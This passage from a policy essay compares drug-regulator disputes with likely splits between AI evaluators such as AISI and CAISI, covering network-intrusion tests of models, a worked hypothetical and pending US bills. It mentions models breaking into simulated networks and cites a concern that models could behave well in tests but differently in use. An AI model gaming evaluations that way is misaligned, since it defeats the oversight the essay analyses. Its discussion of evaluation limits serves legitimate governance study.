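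- No security team was watching the network or responding, so the result can't show whether the models would escape detection or do real damage.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold inside.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems and no real users.
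- The models ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The missing defenders and the setup error both matter for OpenAI's definition. A sceptical evaluator could say that a network with nobody guarding it is not fully "hardened", or that an attack that begins with a foothold does not run from start to finish. AISI's reading still seems better, since the models found their own way through a network that experts had tried to secure, and did so every time. But the setup error was avoidable, and it affected the stage that separates breaking into a network from moving around in one. AISI plans to test those two abilities separately in the next version.

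The agreement between AISI and OpenAI is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks. OpenAI had already put the models in its highest category, so AISI had no reason to argue for a higher one. AISI published its view after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale and about three months after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, too late to inform public debate about either release. A harder test would be a case where a developer rated a model as safe and AISI disagreed, because AISI could then only state its disagreement.

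### No public split over a threshold so far

No two government bodies are publicly known to have disagreed about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The two Astra models would be the obvious ones to check, but there seems to be no published American or EU finding on either.

That absence is weak evidence of agreement. The assessments that CAISI published in 2026 mainly concern Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and use American models for comparison. Its agreements with American developers allow for tests before release, and it may have examined the Astra models without publishing anything. AISI publishes results on both American and Chinese models. The two bodies' public findings therefore overlap mainly on Chinese open-weight models, which are behind the frontier and less likely to be near a threshold like Critical.

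The closest thing to a different reading comes from a private company, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of the model on real software and hardware, with tasks graded by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

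Irregular's result doesn't contradict AISI's, because Irregular tested real products and AISI tested a simulated network. Irregular's result is mostly relevant to OpenAI's first condition for the Critical level, and AISI's to the second. A model needs to meet only one of them. If OpenAI had required both, the same results could have supported opposite ratings of GPT-6 Astra.

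## What the drug cases suggest about a split over one AI model

Government evaluators have not yet publicly disagreed about whether an AI model is too dangerous, so the drug disputes are the nearest thing to a record of how they might disagree. Most of the issues that divided the FDA and the EMA have counterparts in AI testing, though some match closely and others poorly.

### How well each cause carries over

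Surrogate endpoints are the part of the drug cases that carries over best to AI models. Officials test whether a model can break into a simulated network because they think a model that succeeds could help someone attack a real hospital or power company, much as FDA officials thought that clearing plaque would slow dementia. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA now approves most or all new drugs in some fields on surrogate endpoints.

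Researchers can check a drug surrogate against what eventually happens to patients. In the bevacizumab trials, tumours grew more slowly but patients did not live significantly longer. Nobody has a comparable set of cases linking scores on simulated networks to the damage real attackers do, so two evaluators who read the same score differently have little evidence to settle their disagreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed developers, testers and academics and concluded that evaluations are useful but can't establish a product's safety alone, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use, whereas a drug molecule works the same way in both.

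Mixed results divided the agencies over ataluren, but they should divide AI evaluators less. One good result from two drug trials may be luck, because patients improve and decline for many reasons. A model with no hacking ability won't complete a 32-step break-in by luck, so Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts was good evidence that the model could complete one.

Failures are harder to interpret. A drug trial that is too small may hurt the manufacturer by failing a good drug, whereas an AI test that is too short may benefit the developer by passing a dangerous model. For example, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* stresses that premarket review makes the manufacturer prove a drug safe, but in most AI testing today, the evaluator has to find the danger. Two evaluators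 can therefore reach different verdicts because one tried harder than the other, and the one who tried less hard will tend to be more lenient.

For an AI model, the argument about whether half a point on a dementia scale matters would become an argument about where a capability threshold lies. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress that its sponsor has since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Evaluators would argue little about those figures and a great deal about the word "material", which lacks the fixed points of the dementia scale. Suppose they agree that a model raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2 percent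 to 3 percent. That adds at least $10 million a year in expected damage, which one evaluator might call material and another might call small beside the model's benefits.

Releasing a model only to selected users resembles restricting a drug's label. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to a statement reproduced by the Center for American Progress. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, such limits may work better than the label on rosiglitazone, because the company can check who its users are and cut them off, while a family doctor may not know about a patient's heart disease. But attackers try to get around a model's safeguards, whereas doctors don't usually try to get around a label. Nobody can enforce a restriction if the developer publishes the weights.

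Individual officials probably influence decisions about AI models too. Janet Woodcock overruled her reviewers on eteplirsen, and officials above the testers seem to have made the known American decisions about AI models. In a July 2026 statement, the Office of Rep. Lieu said that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An export law doesn't set a standard of scientific evidence for officials to apply.

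An evaluator's closeness to companies may matter more in AI than it did in the Biogen case. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies have strong reasons to behave well in front of the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. Britain's AISI, however, relies on voluntary cooperation, so it needs developers' goodwill to see the next model early. That puts pressure on AISI, though nobody has shown that it has softened a finding.

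### A hypothetical split

Two hypothetical government institutes, North and South, are in different countries. They have the same test report on one model and apply the same threshold: whether the model would let a small criminal group do $1 billion of damage. In the tests, the model broke into a simulated company network with no defenders in six of ten attempts. It then tried 40 tasks on real, fully updated software and found no working attack. Before the tests, both institutes put the chance that such a model was over the threshold at 10 percent. Both think their governments should restrict a model if that chance exceeds 20 percent.

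In one version of the story, the institutes accept different proxies. North thinks few harmless models could break into that network, and that 40 short tasks on real software prove little. South thinks the network is easy to break into because it is undefended, and that criminals have to deal with real software.

| Hypothetical judgement | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is over the threshold, before the tests | 10% | 10% |
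| Likelihood of the network result if the model is over the threshold, relative to if it isn't | 5 times | 1.2 times |
| Likelihood of the real-software result, on the same comparison | 0.8 times | 0.25 times |
| Chance after the tests | 31% | 3% |
| Finding | Restrict | Release |

This dispute resembles the one over aducanumab, in which the regulators disagreed about whether removing plaque predicted a benefit to patients. The institutes agree on how the model performed on the test network but disagree about what that performance predicts, so running the same tests again would not help. A study of whether earlier models that did well on such networks went on to help real attackers might change one institute's mind.

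In the other version, the institutes agree about the evidence and put the chance that the model is dangerous at 15 percent, but they weigh the possible errors differently. North thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, so under the rule that compares the two harms, it restricts above 10 percent. South thinks releasing a dangerous model is only three times as bad, so it restricts above 25 percent. At 15 percent, North restricts the model and South releases it.

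New evidence could fairly easily end this version of the split. A result about twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one would raise South's estimate of the danger above its limit. A reassuring result that cut the odds of danger by a little over a third would bring North's estimate below its limit. The institutes could say in advance which result would change their minds, and a third party could run the test.

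But if both institutes published only a verdict, outsiders could not tell which version had happened. The same uncertainty remains over AMX0035. AI evaluators could avoid this with little extra work by publishing their estimate of the chance and how high it would have to be for them to recommend a restriction.

### Where the comparison fails

In practice, two AI evaluators would rarely work from the same report. Drug agencies read the same company dossier, but AISI and CAISI mostly run their own tests, so their results can differ for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as computing budget. Separate testing also makes the two institutes less likely to share a blind spot like the one over lecanemab's scanning schedule.

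An AI model can also change after it is tested. Carpenter and Ezell write that approval regulation assumes an identifiable unit, which in medicine is the molecule. A developer can retrain a model slightly, or customers can connect it to new software, and either change may alter what it can do. The developer can also tighten or loosen the safeguards in an afternoon. Two evaluators who test a model a month apart may therefore be examining different products with the same name, and either finding may be out of date before anyone compares them. Carpenter and Ezell also describe regulators who approve the original model without ever seeing the modified one.

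Borders matter even more. Europe's refusal of AMX0035 spared European patients its side effects, whatever the FDA did. But when a government bars an AI model at home, its citizens lose the benefits and attackers can still use the model against them from elsewhere. In the hypothetical, suppose South's release means that a restriction in North prevents only a third of the harm. For North, wrongly releasing the model is then three times as bad as wrongly restricting it, instead of nine times. Its limit rises from 10 to 25 percent, so with its estimate of 15 percent it releases the model too. North and South still disagree about the danger, but North no longer has much reason to restrict the model.

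By the same logic, Carpenter and Ezell argue that common rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine, since laboratories and data centres might move to countries with lighter rules. They also caution against assuming a race to the bottom, because European drug regulation used to be less demanding than American regulation and moved towards the American standard. That took decades, though, and a weak drug approval in one country did little damage in others in the meantime.

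No law in force sets how sure an evaluator must be before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. The "substantial evidence" standard for drugs is vague, but American courts, companies and officials have argued about it since 1962, and it puts the burden of proof on the company. Without such a rule for AI, one institute could write that it can't rule out a dangerous capability and another that it found no proof of one. Both statements could correctly describe the same report, but newspapers would treat them as opposite findings.

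Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, which has established measurements and decades of data. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Two AI evaluators could similarly agree and both be wrong because neither thought to test for a particular attack.

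Finally, there may be no safe equivalent of PHOENIX, the trial that settled the AMX0035 dispute. Evaluators can't give criminals a model to see whether they cause a catastrophe. They can monitor use after release and collect incident reports, but a period without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous model had a 2 percent chance of contributing to a disaster in a given year, a year without one would lower North and South's shared estimate only from 15 percent to 14.7. Follow-up in medicine is imperfect too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies.

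### The argument over an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product. Each part strengthens the other, because a company runs its tests properly when the results decide whether it can sell. The idea gained attention in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, proposed an FDA-like regime for AI at a congressional hearing. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

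Some supporters of stricter rules doubted that the approach would work for base models. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argued that it transfers most directly to particular uses, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does its job. For base models, the institute saw "potentially intractable challenges". The FDA's record fits this view. It had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), and each had a defined medical purpose.

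The objection is weaker for the dangers that concern AISI and CAISI. A model's ability to hack doesn't depend much on whether a bank or a school uses it, so testing each use separately would miss the problem. Evaluators may be able to test for a dangerous capability without choosing a particular use, which they can't do for efficacy or fairness.

Libertarian writers opposed approval rules for AI from the start, arguing that self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits could control AI's harms. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval rules coexist with all of these in many industries. They still find two large obstacles: regulators would struggle to enforce testing and release rules, and AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval depends. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody oversees AI developers on a similar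 scale.

They think neither obstacle is permanent. The American drug law of 1906 let the government remove products but not block them in advance. The US began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. They suggest that AI regulation could develop in the same way, starting with lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting. They concede that under a gradual approach, the worst harms might happen before regulators have learned enough. Hacking tests have improved a great deal since they wrote in 2024, but nobody has yet standardised them or established how the results relate to real harm.

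*Certified Safe* is more favourable. It asks for "earnest consideration" of approval rules and sets out seven steps that should come first, three of them urgent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that a proposed pre-release gate would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. It also questions plans to build a private testing industry from nothing, since there are about five frontier developers and the government might test their models faster and more independently.

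Legislators moved away from licensing for a while. OpenAI had supported it in 2023, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later consensus around published safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of that kind. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after that, most visibly among Trump administration officials. By July, the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress argued that the United States already had government approval in practice.

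### The bills before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It joined the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test | How the government could stop a model |
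|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block models, with emergency powers almost at once |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

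The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. It would also make splits easier to see, since a missing approval is public. The SAFE AI Act departs further from the FDA's method because government staff would test the models, whereas the FDA reviews trials that the company has run. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which is sensible because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, someone can steal an unreleased model, while a failed drug can sit on a shelf.

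Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the current pace of AI development, the regulator would start work on models several generations newer than those the Act's drafters had in mind.

The FRONTIER Act gives an evaluator the least to apply. Without binding standards, an official who blocked a model would have to rely on the general idea of danger, as CHMP members relied on "benefit-risk balance", but without their decades of precedent. Numerical thresholds in a bill don't solve this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have applied only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage was at stake. That threshold is close to the July FRONTIER Act's definition, yet Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety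 first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

The December bills also leave room for disagreement inside the United States. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three new bills would displace stronger state rules, and Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). California could therefore one day restrict a model that the Commerce Department had cleared, though American states seldom try to restrict federally approved drugs.

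### What to expect

The first public split over a threshold will probably concern hacking, because AISI and CAISI publish most in that field and its simulated tests are far removed from the harm they stand in for. As in the hypothetical, the disputed model will probably do well on simulated networks and badly on real, updated software. If its results agree across both kinds of test and the evaluators still split, surrogates matter less than the drug cases suggest.

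AI evaluators will probably disagree most about models near a threshold, which for the next few years means new models within about six months of the frontier. The FDA and EMA have disagreed far more often about a drug's early promise than about its final approval. AI evaluators will probably rarely disagree about a model that is a year behind the frontier, or one that passes every test as easily as GPT-6.2 Astra passed AISI's.

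Most disagreements will be about conditions. Of the first ten public splits between government evaluators, at least seven should concern safeguards, who may have access, or how far a model trails the frontier, and no more than three should be over whether a model is dangerous or safe. A case like aducanumab's, in which one side of the Atlantic allows the sale of a product that the other rejects, is the least likely form. If it happens, the EU will probably be restricting a model already on sale in America. Some disagreements will never become public, because a company that expects trouble in Europe can delay its launch there, much as Biogen withdrew its application before a final refusal.

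When evaluators disagree about an AI model, they will usually attribute the disagreement to differences in their tests. Different data explained only seven of 58 cases in which the FDA and the EMA disagreed about promising drugs. For AI, the share should be above half because the evaluators produce their own data. This prediction would be wrong if AISI and another body shared one set of results and still regularly disagreed.

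An evaluator whose findings trigger a ban will probably be slower to declare a threshold crossed than one that only publishes reports, because companies will fight the first evaluator's findings in court. The drug cases don't directly support this prediction, since both agencies had to decide, so it is the least certain of these predictions. If it is right, AISI would declare the threshold crossed before the American regulator did for most models that both had tested.

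Splits over AI models will probably also be short. Ataluren stayed on sale in Europe for more than ten years while the FDA kept refusing to approve it. Few AI models stay in use for two years, so most disputes should end within a year, when a stronger model replaces the disputed one. Before the end of 2028, it is unlikely that any evaluator will reverse a published finding because a later study showed what the model did in the real world.
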